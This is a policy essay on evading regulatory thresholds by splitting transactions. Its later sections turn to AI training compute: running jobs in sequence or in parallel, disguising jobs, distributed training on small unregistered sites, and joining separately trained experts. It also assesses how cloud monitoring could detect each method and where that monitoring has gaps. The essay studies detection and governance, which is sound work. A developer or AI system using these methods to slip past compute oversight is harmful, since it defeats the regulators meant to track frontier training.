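A US bank adds up one person's cash for one day, so a customer who knows this can stay under the limit by spreading the cash over several days. In other fields, lawmakers have counted activity over a longer period, or counted every step of a plan, however long it takes. Some have also made the reason for the split matter, as Congress did with structuring.

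### Adding up a year

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts transfers of Americans' data to China and a few other countries, and to people and companies tied to them. For most kinds of data, the rule applies only to large amounts. Its section *Bulk* (2025) defines these as human genomic data on more than 100 people, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints from more than 1,000 people, or precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. The count adds together all covered transactions between the same US person and the same foreign person over the preceding 12 months.

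Suppose a laboratory sells a Chinese company the genomes of 40 Americans in January, another 40 in May and another 40 in September. A one-day count would never exceed 40, but the rule counts sales over 12 months, so it applies in September, when the total reaches 120.

Because the 12-month period rolls forward, a company can't reset its total by waiting for a new calendar year. China also limits exports of personal data, but its count restarts every January 1. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally needs a government security review once it has sent abroad the data of more than 1 million people since the start of the year, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. On that count alone, a company could send the data of 900,000 people in December and another 900,000 in January without a review. A rolling count applies the limit to any 12-month period, so it would include both transfers.

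A seller can stay under a rolling limit by spreading sales across years or buyers. The laboratory could sell 100 genomes a year for ten years, and the buyer would end up with 1,000. It could also sell 100 to each of several unrelated buyers, because the rule counts each pair of seller and buyer separately. The Justice Department's rule also forbids transactions that have the purpose of evading it, so US data law, like US banking law, tests both the total and the purpose.

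A count over time has another weakness when the thing counted is information. By the time the laboratory's total passes 100, the buyer already has 80 genomes and can keep them. The department therefore set no threshold for the data it considers most dangerous, so nobody can avoid the rule by splitting transfers. White & Case (2026) explains that the rule covers "government-related" data in any quantity, which includes personal data linked to current or former government employees and precise location data for certain sensitive areas. Having no threshold is tolerable only because the category is narrow. If the department had done the same for all health data, the rule would have caught a great many ordinary dealings.

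### Steps in one plan

Under the step transaction doctrine in US tax law, a court can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the result. Whether the steps count together depends on the plan behind them rather than on whether they fall within the same year. Courts have used three tests to decide when to combine steps, and they don't always agree on which one applies.

The strictest is the binding commitment test, under which a court combines the steps only if, when the taxpayer took the first one, there was already an obligation to take the later ones. The Supreme Court applied it in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company had distributed about 57% of the shares in a new company in 1961 and the rest in 1963. Shareholders would have escaped tax on the first distribution if the two had counted as one. The Court refused to combine them, because nothing in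 1961 had obliged the company to finish the job. (It was the taxpayers who wanted the steps counted together. Tax law has thresholds that people want to be above as well as below.)

Under the end result test, a court combines steps if the taxpayer intended them from the start as parts of a single transaction to reach a particular result. Under the mutual interdependence test, it combines steps if one would have been pointless without the others.

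The tests can give different results on the same facts. The defendant in *Anzalone* bought twelve cashier's cheques, worth $100,500 in total, over about two and a half weeks and sent them all to one stockbroker. The binding commitment test would treat the purchases separately, because buying the first cheque didn't oblige him to buy a second. The interdependence test probably would too, because a single $8,500 cheque still buys some bonds. But if he had planned all the purchases at the start, the end result test would add them up to $100,500.

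The end result test depends on whether a person intended the final result, not on whether he intended to avoid a rule. In a structuring case, a prosecutor has to prove that the customer wanted to escape a report. Under the end result test, it would be enough to prove that he wanted $100,500 of bonds and meant to buy the cheques to pay for them. That is usually much easier, because people leave records of what they want to achieve and rarely write down which rule they hope to escape. Like other aggregate tests, this one treats an innocent person who carries out one plan in several steps the same as an evader.

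EU law requires authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before permitting them, but many types of project need an assessment only above a certain size. Ireland set the limit for peat extraction at 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state could not set limits in a way that ignored the cumulative effect of smaller projects, and that splitting projects must not defeat the law's purpose. No peat project in Ireland had ever been assessed, although small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was steadily destroying bogs.

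The peat diggers did not need a common plan, or even to know each other, for their effects to add up. Intent also did not matter in the court's 2009 decision on a power line between Italy and Austria. High-voltage lines needed an assessment if they were longer than 15 km. This one ran about 7 km in Austria and roughly 40 km in Italy. The line was split by the border rather than by any attempt to avoid an assessment, but the court held that Austria still had to require one because the line was a single project.

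A power line is obviously one project, but the court had a harder case in 2008, when Madrid had divided the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road into separate projects. The court repeated that a developer could not avoid an assessment by splitting a project, but left the Spanish court to decide whether the works belonged together. Under a plan-based test, someone always has to make that judgment, and there is no formula for it. For example, a city that improves its roads every year for thirty years has arguably carried out either one project or thirty.

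### Why the parties divided the deal

US merger law combines the two approaches. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a merger above a certain size and wait while the agencies review it. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010), if the parties use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, the agencies disregard it and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". The agencies therefore use the parties' intent to decide whether to look past the form of a deal, and then apply the size threshold to the whole deal.

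In the rule's own example, a company owns twenty hardware stores, each separately incorporated, and wants to sell them all to one buyer for more than $50 million, the basic notification threshold at the time, before annual adjustments. The parties sign five contracts, each covering four stores for $12 million, and complete them on five successive days. None of the five sales needs a notification on its own. Because the parties appear to have used five contracts to avoid notification, the agencies would treat them as one sale for $60 million.

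Real cases have been more elaborate. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, when the filing threshold was $15 million. A partnership between Beazer and two financial institutions then bought more. On paper the partnership was a separate buyer with no parent, so nobody filed. Beazer later paid a $760,000 penalty, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), which defends a fairly narrow reading of the rule.

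Toshiba and Canon paid larger penalties in 2019, at $2.5 million each. Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical equipment business before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016, which left no time for an antitrust review. So Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single nonvoting share, while a specially created company held the voting shares. Canon exercised the options in December, after the review. The Federal Trade Commission objected that Toshiba had already given up the business by the time anyone filed, so the agencies would have had no effective way to stop an illegal deal. The two penalties together were less than a tenth of 1% of the price, which can't have been much of a deterrent for a company that urgently needed the money.

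Toshiba had an honest reason for the structure, which was to stay solvent. The commission's staff answered that a legitimate motive is no defence if the benefit comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Parties who choose a structure for an unrelated tax benefit have not broken the rule, even if it happens to delay a filing. This is a useful way to test intent without guessing at motives, because officials can work out what the parties gained from the structure and ask whether they would still have gained it if they had filed on time. But HSF Kramer points out that parties who price a deal just under the threshold, even expressly to avoid filing, have not violated the rule, because they really have bought less than the threshold amount.

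Someone with $27,000 who deposits $9,000 and keeps the rest at home has avoided a report but hasn't split a deposit. The law against structuring is aimed at people who deposit the whole sum but split it to make it look smaller.

A recent deal is harder to classify. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired Groq's chief executive, president and core engineers. Under long-standing policy, neither a nonexclusive licence nor the hiring of staff counts as an acquisition, whatever the price, so the companies did not file. In March 2026 Senators Warren and Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia might have broken the avoidance rule.

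HSF Kramer thinks it did not, since Groq stayed in business, remained free to license the same technology to others, and had no secret agreement to hand over the rest later. Another view is that the filing rule misses the combined value of Nvidia's licence and its hiring. With the hardware stores, an official who ignores the five contracts can add up the values and find a sale worth $60 million. The licence and the hiring each count as zero under the rule, so their total is also zero, even though a company's technology and the people who understand it may together be most of what a buyer would want from owning it. An instruction to look at the substance therefore helps only if officials may count things that the law otherwise leaves out.

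China's data export rules contain a shorter ban. A company below the limits for a security review can often send personal data abroad under a standard contract, which it files with the authorities. Article 4 of the 2023 measures on those contracts forbids companies to use methods such as splitting quantities to send data under a contract when the law requires a review. This covers the gap left by restarting the count on January 1. A company that deliberately held back half of its customer records until New Year would struggle to explain why, while one whose December and January exports were unrelated could presumably show that.

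The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) contains a more detailed ban for large technology companies. It puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run services such as app stores and search engines on which many businesses depend. The thresholds include 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company might try to stay under that number by turning one service with 60 million users into two with 30 million each. Article 13, reproduced in the European Union's *Anti-circumvention*, forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to circumvent the thresholds, whether by contract, by technical means or in any other way.

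The most useful part of Article 13 is probably the next sentence, which lets the European Commission designate a company a gatekeeper even if it has split its service this way. The Commission doesn't have to win a penalty case first and then wait for the company to put the service back together. It can also demand any information it considers necessary as soon as it suspects a split, which helps because the company knows why its engineers divided the product.

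### A measure that doesn't shrink

All of these rules leave the unit alone and change what officials add up. In 2023 the US government tried changing the unit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits applied to each chip and depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia legally designed chips for China to stay under that speed limit, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The government also worried that buyers might get around the limits by combining a larger number of smaller chips.

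The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the speed limit and added "performance density". The rule first gives each chip a score for total processing performance, which is roughly its operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply to a data centre chip with

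- a total performance of 4,800 or more, or
- a total performance of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

A density limit is hard to avoid by dividing a chip, because the parts have the same density as the whole. If a designer cuts a chip with performance P and area A into n equal parts, each part has performance P/n and area A/n, so its density is still P/A. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the early 2020s, has a performance of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. Rhodium Group's *All In* notes that the government set the limit just below that figure.

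If an A100 were cut into three, each piece would have a performance of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04 and the export control would still apply. If it were cut into four, each piece would have a performance of 1,248, which is under the 1,600 floor, so this control would no longer apply. The rule needs a floor because small modern chips can be dense but useless for training large AI models. With that floor, a density rule makes splitting more awkward without quite ending it. Buyers would need more chips and more wiring to get the same result, and at some point it isn't worth the trouble.

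Designers can also do the opposite and lower a chip's density by making it large for its performance. A second, looser set of limits covers chips with a performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both ranges. So the government had to tell Nvidia separately, in 2025, that the chip needed a licence.

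Since then the government has returned to counting shipments together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allows case-by-case approval of exports to China of chips with a performance score below 21,000 and limited memory speed, including Nvidia's much more powerful H200. Officials previously presumed they would refuse such exports. An exporter must certify, among other things, that China and Macau together will get at most half as many units of the chip as American customers do. The cap covers the product's total shipments, so an exporter can't avoid it by splitting an order among several licences. A manufacturer also can't restart the count by renaming a chip, because only products already on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualify.

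In November 2026 the government extended the controls to computing that foreign companies rent instead of buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

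Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total performance of 12,000,000, or about 2,400 A100s. The government adds up the chips in one data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Two unconnected sites that each provide 11,000,000 therefore stay below the threshold, but linking them brings the total to 22,000,000. This comes closer than the density limit to measuring how much computing a company can use together, which is what the government cares about. However, operators can arrange their sites to stay below the threshold. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised those with several sites to consider whether the government might add them up, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from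 the rest.

### Orders that no supplier sees whole

Every rule so far depends on somebody being able to see all the parts, which sellers of synthetic DNA often can't do. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers for ordinary research, and many suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. A customer could try to avoid those checks by dividing an order among several suppliers.

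The parts of a split DNA order add up, because each delivery gives the customer more of a sequence. They also combine, because a piece that looks unremarkable may matter only once someone joins it to others. A supplier that keeps good records can look at all of one customer's orders together, as a bank does with deposits, but it cannot see what the customer has bought elsewhere. A bank cannot see deposits at other banks either, but it reports suspicious activity to a government database, where investigators can compare reports from different banks. DNA suppliers have generally had no equivalent database to report to.

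Applying an aggregate test therefore requires some kind of sharing. The least intrusive option would be for suppliers to tell each other which customers they have refused. This would stop someone who fails one check from trying the next company, but it would not catch a customer who never fails a check. To catch that customer, somebody would have to compare orders across suppliers. Suppliers have good reasons to resist this. Orders reveal what their customers are researching, sometimes before a patent application, and a central record of suspicious orders would be dangerous if it leaked. Cryptography may help, since it can let suppliers compare data without revealing it to each other, but it would not settle who investigates a match.

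Policy has moved slowly towards sharing. A US framework from 2024 made screening a condition for purchases with federal research money. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace it, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan called for a mechanism through which suppliers could share data to identify fraudulent or malicious customers. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, and a US Senate bill from 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make screening a legal requirement. Mandatory screening matters for splitting too, because a customer can buy the missing piece from a supplier that stays outside the sharing system.

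### Do people really crowd under thresholds?

People adjust to stay under a threshold, at least when crossing it would disadvantage them and they control the amount being measured. Economists can use bunching analysis to measure this behavior without identifying anyone who did it.

Suppose a rule applies to contracts worth 20 million or more. A researcher sorts all contracts by value into narrow bands, say 19 to 20 million, 20 to 21 million and so on, and counts the contracts in each. Without a rule, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next, usually falling as contracts get larger. The researcher fits a curve to the bands well away from 20 million and uses it to predict how many contracts the bands near the limit should contain. The excess is then

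(observed number − expected number) / expected number.

If the curve predicts 100 contracts just below the limit and there are 140, the excess is 40%.

A 2006 reform in the Czech Republic let public officials choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts below new thresholds, instead of holding an open competition. For construction work, the threshold was 20 million crowns. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contract values clustered just below the new thresholds after the reform. A preference for round numbers doesn't explain the change, because it would have produced the same clustering before the reform.

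Palguta and Pertold also found that the manipulation made contracts about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which Czech law then allowed. An overworked official might stay under the limit to avoid months of paperwork, but that doesn't readily explain why such firms would benefit. Still, the finding doesn't prove that any particular contract was corrupt.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) applied the method to US mergers in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*. They found about 40% more deals than expected just below the value at which companies must notify the antitrust agencies. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to assign them a lower value. This weakens the defence that the deals are really below the threshold, since some buyers may be paying in ways that the official price leaves out. After such deals, the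 buyers' share values, profit margins and prices rose, and so did their competitors'. If the deals had merely made the buyers more efficient, their competitors should have suffered.

Neither study shows how much of the crowding comes from splitting. A contract for 19.9 million might be half of a larger job, a job that officials trimmed to fit, or a 21 million job with an understated price. In principle, the number of contracts at each value could help distinguish splitting from the other two. Trimming or understating a contract moves it from just above the limit to just below it. Splitting a contract in two removes one from further up, perhaps from around 40 million, and adds two below the limit. Widespread splitting should therefore add more contracts below the limit than it removes above it. This would be hard to see, because the missing contracts would be spread over a wide range of values.

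Bunching analysis also misses anyone careful enough to stay well away from the limit. Wollmann (2019) used a different design in *Stealth Consolidation*. Around the start of 2001, Congress raised the main threshold for merger notification from $15 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by about 70%. Wollmann compared deals that had just become exempt with deals that still required notification. Investigations of the newly exempt deals dropped almost to zero, while the number of newly exempt deals between competitors rose sharply. There was no such increase among deals that still required notification.

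Some of those newly exempt deals were part of a series of small acquisitions, a pattern that none of the avoidance rules handles well. A company can buy twenty small rivals from twenty different owners over ten years and end up dominating its market. Each purchase is a real, complete transaction at an honest price, so the agencies have no disguised sale to uncover. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies said that when a merger is part of a series, they may examine the whole series. But they can do so only if they learn of the small deals, and a company doesn't have to notify them of a deal below the threshold.

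## How can an AI project be split, and can the splitting be detected?

An AI developer can split a project during training or at release. In training, it can divide the computing work into jobs that each stay below a limit on training compute. At release, it can publish several components, each under whatever limit applies to a release, for other people to combine.

A developer who splits training across several jobs has to combine the work to get a finished model. That usually means passing half-trained weights, or updates to them, between the jobs, which the cloud company renting out the computers may notice. A developer who splits a release doesn't have to combine the parts, because somebody else does that later on their own machines.

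### Jobs in sequence, in parallel and in disguise

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms of compute structuring.

The simplest way to split a project is to run jobs in sequence, much as Jane cashed her two cheques on different days. Training is gradual, so a developer can divide one long run into several shorter jobs, perhaps at different cloud companies, with each job starting from the partly trained weights the last one saved. Seferis and Fist consider this the most practical form of splitting, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

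Running jobs in parallel is harder. Several groups of chips each train a copy of the model on different data, and they regularly share their updates so that the copies don't drift apart. Developers already do this inside a single data centre. To split the work, a developer puts the copies in different accounts or at different companies, with much slower connections between them.

A developer can also disguise training as something the rule doesn't cover, such as a weather simulation or the everyday running of a finished model. A disguised job can be one part of a split training run, though disguising a job doesn't by itself split anything.

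### Adding up one customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist propose an aggregate test for cloud companies to run. For each job, the company would record which chips the customer reserved and for how long, how fast data moves between the machines, how much data enters and leaves, and how much energy the job uses. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Seferis and Fist cite and Fist co-wrote. The company would not look at the customer's code or training data.

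The company then sorts the jobs. If a customer declares that a job is training, the company accepts this. Otherwise, it compares the job's total number of operations, number of operations per second, and speed of data between machines with preset levels. A job that reaches all three levels counts as training, a job that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training", and a job that reaches none counts as something else.

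For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening jobs of 10^24 operations or more, because a small job may turn out to be part of a large one. Even a job of that size is expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, equates 10^25 operations with about $7 million of computing, so 10^24 would cost around $700,000.

The method then adds up a customer's jobs that might be training and that run one after another. It includes jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a certain amount of data, which suggests that they are working on the same model. If the total reaches the legal limit, or the combined work is going too fast, the system marks the customer for inspection.

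Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a company wants to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26. It runs ten jobs of 1.5 × 10^25 operations each, in sequence, at three cloud companies. Each job is well below the limit but 15 times the screening floor, so the cloud companies record it as possible training and report it under the customer's identifier. The seventh job brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and an official can step in before the last three run. If the customer has already booked all ten jobs, the full total is visible at the start, because the method also counts future bookings.

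The customer could split the run into smaller pieces, but it would need more than 150 to get each below the floor, and the limit on operations per second would still apply. Seferis and Fist propose setting that limit low enough that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 per second, roughly the peak speed of a thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Someone could still train that slowly, but Seferis and Fist expect the rest of the field to have advanced by the time the model was finished.

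They argue that disguising a job can only add to it. A developer can put fake traffic on top of a training run, but the run still needs the same number of operations. This argument is convincing for the total number of operations, and it means that the cloud company doesn't have to work out exactly what each job is.

The method can produce false alarms. One high measurement makes a job suspicious, so it could flag a weather service or a company that runs a popular chatbot. It also doesn't check whether jobs run in sequence are related, so a laboratory that trains ten unrelated models with 1.5 × 10^25 operations each looks just like the company in the example. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because very few companies buy so much computing, so inspectors would not have many innocent customers to visit. That seems reasonable when the consequence is only an inspection.

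The method as written also has a gap, because its list of jobs includes those that are running or booked but not those that have finished. A customer who booked one job at a time would never build up a total, so a working system would have to keep a record of finished jobs too.

### Whose jobs are they?

Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and don't test the method on real workloads. They note that the public records of cloud workloads, which other researchers have used to test ways of classifying jobs, don't represent frontier training. So nobody knows how many split runs the method would miss, or how many innocent customers it would flag.

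The method's largest assumption is that cloud companies know who their customers are and share their records, since it can't otherwise add up all of one customer's jobs. Seferis and Fist expect that fewer than ten companies will be able to host frontier training, which would make sharing easier, but they acknowledge that such reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political. If the company in the example uses ten names at cloud companies that don't compare records, the method counts ten customers with 1.5 × 10^25 operations each and flags none of them for exceeding the limit. Ratzlaf similarly kept each bank's daily total under the reporting limit by getting each cheque from a different bank.

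A 2023 US executive order would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, but it stopped applying in January 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for identity checks, citing Shenzhen University, a Chinese institution with government links that used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The arrangement became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

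The European study is less optimistic in its chapter on verification. It warns that a sufficiently motivated developer might escape oversight by splitting work between cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad. A cloud company's records are also less useful as an independent check when the company and the developer belong to the same group, as they sometimes do. The study suggests that the EU could start with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove that they complied.

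However, the chapter also describes checks on the finished model, which don't depend on anyone noticing the separate jobs. A regulator can estimate training compute in two ways, from the chips and hours used or from the model itself. For the most common type of language model, the second estimate is roughly

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, however many jobs the developer used. If the developer declares only the last of ten equal jobs, its hardware records will show 1.5 × 10^25. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, according to the study, but a gap of more than ten would be evidence of a false report. This one is right at that level. The weakness is that the regulator has to know how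 much text the developer used, and a developer who hides nine jobs could also lie about that.

A regulator could also estimate how much compute a model was trained with from how well it performs, since models trained with more compute generally do better. This would be useful for spot checks, but training methods improve quickly. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. That is a factor of about nine over two years, nearly enough to make the ten-job model look like an efficient model trained in one job.

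Inspection also raises a legal problem. An official who wants to know whether ten jobs trained one model may need to look inside them, which the cloud company's routine measurements don't require. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) finds significant constitutional concerns in the US where monitoring requires access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build ways of decrypting it.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, doubts that any of this will last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, Ball argues that setting a compute threshold for an identity check shows people exactly how to avoid it, by keeping the work at each data centre below the threshold.

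This is a good objection to a check that starts at the legal limit, but a weaker one to a check that starts a hundred times lower, because staying under the lower threshold takes far more jobs, sites or false names. Ball, however, expects splitting to get easier. Nearly everyone in AI has a reason to want training to work across many sites. Large companies can't get enough electricity at any one site, universities would like to pool their chips, and Chinese developers have to use whatever chips they can get. Training across several sites will therefore often be innocent, which makes it a poor sign of evasion.

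### Many small sites

Ball wasn't sure in 2024 that large-scale training across many sites would ever work. Developers normally keep a large run in one data centre because, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, ordinary methods depend on very fast connections, identical chips, and hardware that the operator owns and that fails only occasionally. Large runs are difficult even in a data centre. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model.

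Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for multiple steps before sharing updates. Sharing every 20 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 20, and compressing the updates cuts it further. Seferis and Fist's main evidence came from models with at most a billion parameters, trained on four servers. They argued that even after a thousandfold reduction, the traffic from training a frontier model would be large and regular enough to notice.

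*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with anyone free to contribute computers. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, including Meta's Llama 2, which was already old by then. Training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a two-hundredth of 10^26.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to find out whether these methods would let a developer train a large model without registering its chips. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. MIRI researchers had proposed an international agreement that would make owners register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. In the simulation,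 the developer splits the training across many sites that are each too small to register and are connected by consumer broadband.

It found that a developer could, at a price. Within two years, hardware worth $1.6 million would be enough to pass 10^24 operations, $31 million enough for 10^25, and $3.8 billion enough for 10^26. These are alarming numbers for the lower limits. For 10^26 they are less so, because of how much work the sites would waste. The simulator calculates

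local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ.

The first factor, η, is the share of the work that remains useful when it is spread across sites. The rest is lost mainly because copies of the model drift apart between updates. The second, χ, is a penalty for training a model of the wrong size. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to use a small model and train it for far too long.

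In the 10^26 case, η is about 0.39 and χ about 0.21. The sites perform roughly 2.5 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to 10^26 in one data centre. The finished model is only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25, which is about what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Better training methods since then would help, but Rahman's conclusion that such a network could match current frontier models goes further than the simulator's figures support. A legal limit, however, usually counts all operations performed, useful or not. A developer could therefore cross 10^26 for well under $3.8 billion, though the model would be worse.

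The estimates at the top of the range are also uncertain. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model of up to 16 billion parameters, then extended them to up to 250 times more copies and models up to 300 times larger. Most of Rahman's guesses are deliberately pessimistic, and *Covenant-72B* did better than several of them. But Rahman assumes that the developer has all the good training text it needs and can keep the sites hidden for up to two years.

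That length of time comes from a formula for the longest training run worth attempting,

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When these grow quickly, a developer who starts later with better tools soon overtakes one who is still finishing a long run. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. If an international agreement slowed progress as much as Rahman expects, T would rise to about two years. This is awkward for Seferis and Fist, who treat a run of three years or more as safe because the frontier will have moved on. The better an agreement works at slowing AI down, the longer an evader can afford to take.

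The developer Rahman describes owns its hardware, so no cloud company can add up its jobs. Internet providers would be poorly placed to detect the project. Each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average speed of an American home connection, and most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider would have to pick the sites out from millions of households. Seferis and Fist's point about noticing traffic still applies to cloud companies, because a cloud company knows which of its machines are running a large job and can ask why they are sending data out.

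Rahman therefore recommends looking for the hardware and the people. Rahman gives the best rating to a chip registry with location verification, high against private evaders and medium against governments. Rewards for whistleblowers come next. A network of hundreds or thousands of sites needs many people to install and repair it, and any of them might report it, though rewards would do little against a government operating in its own territory. Investigators could also trace the money, since few organisations can buy billions of dollars' worth of chips unnoticed, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice. Finding one site might lead them to the others.

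The remaining recommendation is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Chips with a lot of memory for their speed let an evader fit a larger model into each unregistered site. Rahman would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary from April, estimates that this would nearly double an evader's costs. The full paper, from May, lowers the increase to about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 operations. Both versions estimate that the evader would need about five times as many sites. The rule may not help much at other sizes, because the cheapest arrangements Rahman lists for 10^24 and 10^26 operations already fit within the memory limit.

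### Parts that someone else joins

Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails if developers can train parts of a model with almost no communication and combine them at the end. The method counts parallel jobs together only if they exchange data, and these jobs would exchange almost none. A simple remedy for a single customer is to add up all parallel jobs, whether or not they communicate, and accept more false alarms. No such remedy exists when the parts come from different developers, as they would in a split release.

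Developers usually combine such parts in a mixture of experts, a model with several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component, called a router, that selects which experts process each token. They normally train the experts and the router together.

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, showed that they could train the experts separately. They made three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined these with the original into a single mixture-of-experts model. The parts didn't work together well enough at first, so the researchers trained the whole model further, which took 23% of the compute they used beyond Llama 2's original training.

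Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, managed without that last step. They wanted organisations with private data, such as hospitals, to contribute to a model without sharing the data. Each contributor trains an expert next to a frozen copy of the same public model. Because every expert learns to work with that model, the experts also work fairly well with each other. In a test with four parts, the public model alone averaged 36.9 over a range of tasks and the best single expert averaged 42.5. Joined without further training, the parts scored 46.7, and lightly tuning the router on public data raised this to 47.8. Without the training that fitted the experts to the public model, the joined parts scored only 38.8.

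Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. They added separately trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished model, and its overall score rose from 31.3 to 49.1.

All three groups compared their joined models with models trained together. The scores are averages over different tasks, so they can be compared only within a row.

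| Study | Parts joined | Trained together | What the two had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 47.9 | 44.5 | Training data |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 47.9 | 47.3 | Roughly the same compute |
| Shi and colleagues | 47.8 | 46.3 | Compute |
| Shi and colleagues | 47.8 | 51.5 | Training data, with double the compute for the model trained together |
| Morrison and colleagues | 49.1 | 50.5 | New training data |

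With about the same compute, joining separately trained parts worked slightly better than training them together. The model trained together was clearly better when Shi's group gave it all the data and twice the compute. Averages can also hide larger gaps. In Morrison's tests, the joined model matched full retraining on mathematics but scored 49.9 on code, against 59.6 for the retrained model. The joined model was also several times larger, which makes it more expensive to run.

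Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, found something similar with much smaller models. Specialists joined by a router did about 0.5% better than a single model trained with the same compute, which is practically a tie, and a larger single model beat both. The joined model runs every specialist on every token, so running twenty specialists takes about twenty times as much compute as running one. Kumaresan also gives a formula that predicts how much joining will help from how far the specialists have moved from their starting point. The formula is rough and based on six data points. For the main experiment, it predicts a gain of about 10% over the best specialist, but the measured gain was 7.7%.

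These experiments were all far from the frontier of AI, with starting models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and tests that were mostly exam questions and short programming problems. But they show that people who never share data or communicate during training can produce components that work well together, which is the hard part of a split release.

### How much could joining get past a limit?

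For a limit on training compute, the answer may be not very much, because the parts need a common ancestor. Kumaresan found that the one strict requirement was for all specialists to start from exactly the same weights. Somebody has to train that starting model in the ordinary way, and it accounts for most of the work. Shi's group trained their public model on a trillion tokens and all the experts on 400 billion. Llama 2 had seen 2 trillion tokens before Sukhbaatar's group added 533 billion. If a developer followed the same proportions with a starting model just under 10^26 operations, the joined model would total only about 1.3 to 1.4 × 10^26. (This is approximate, because it counts tokens instead of operations.)

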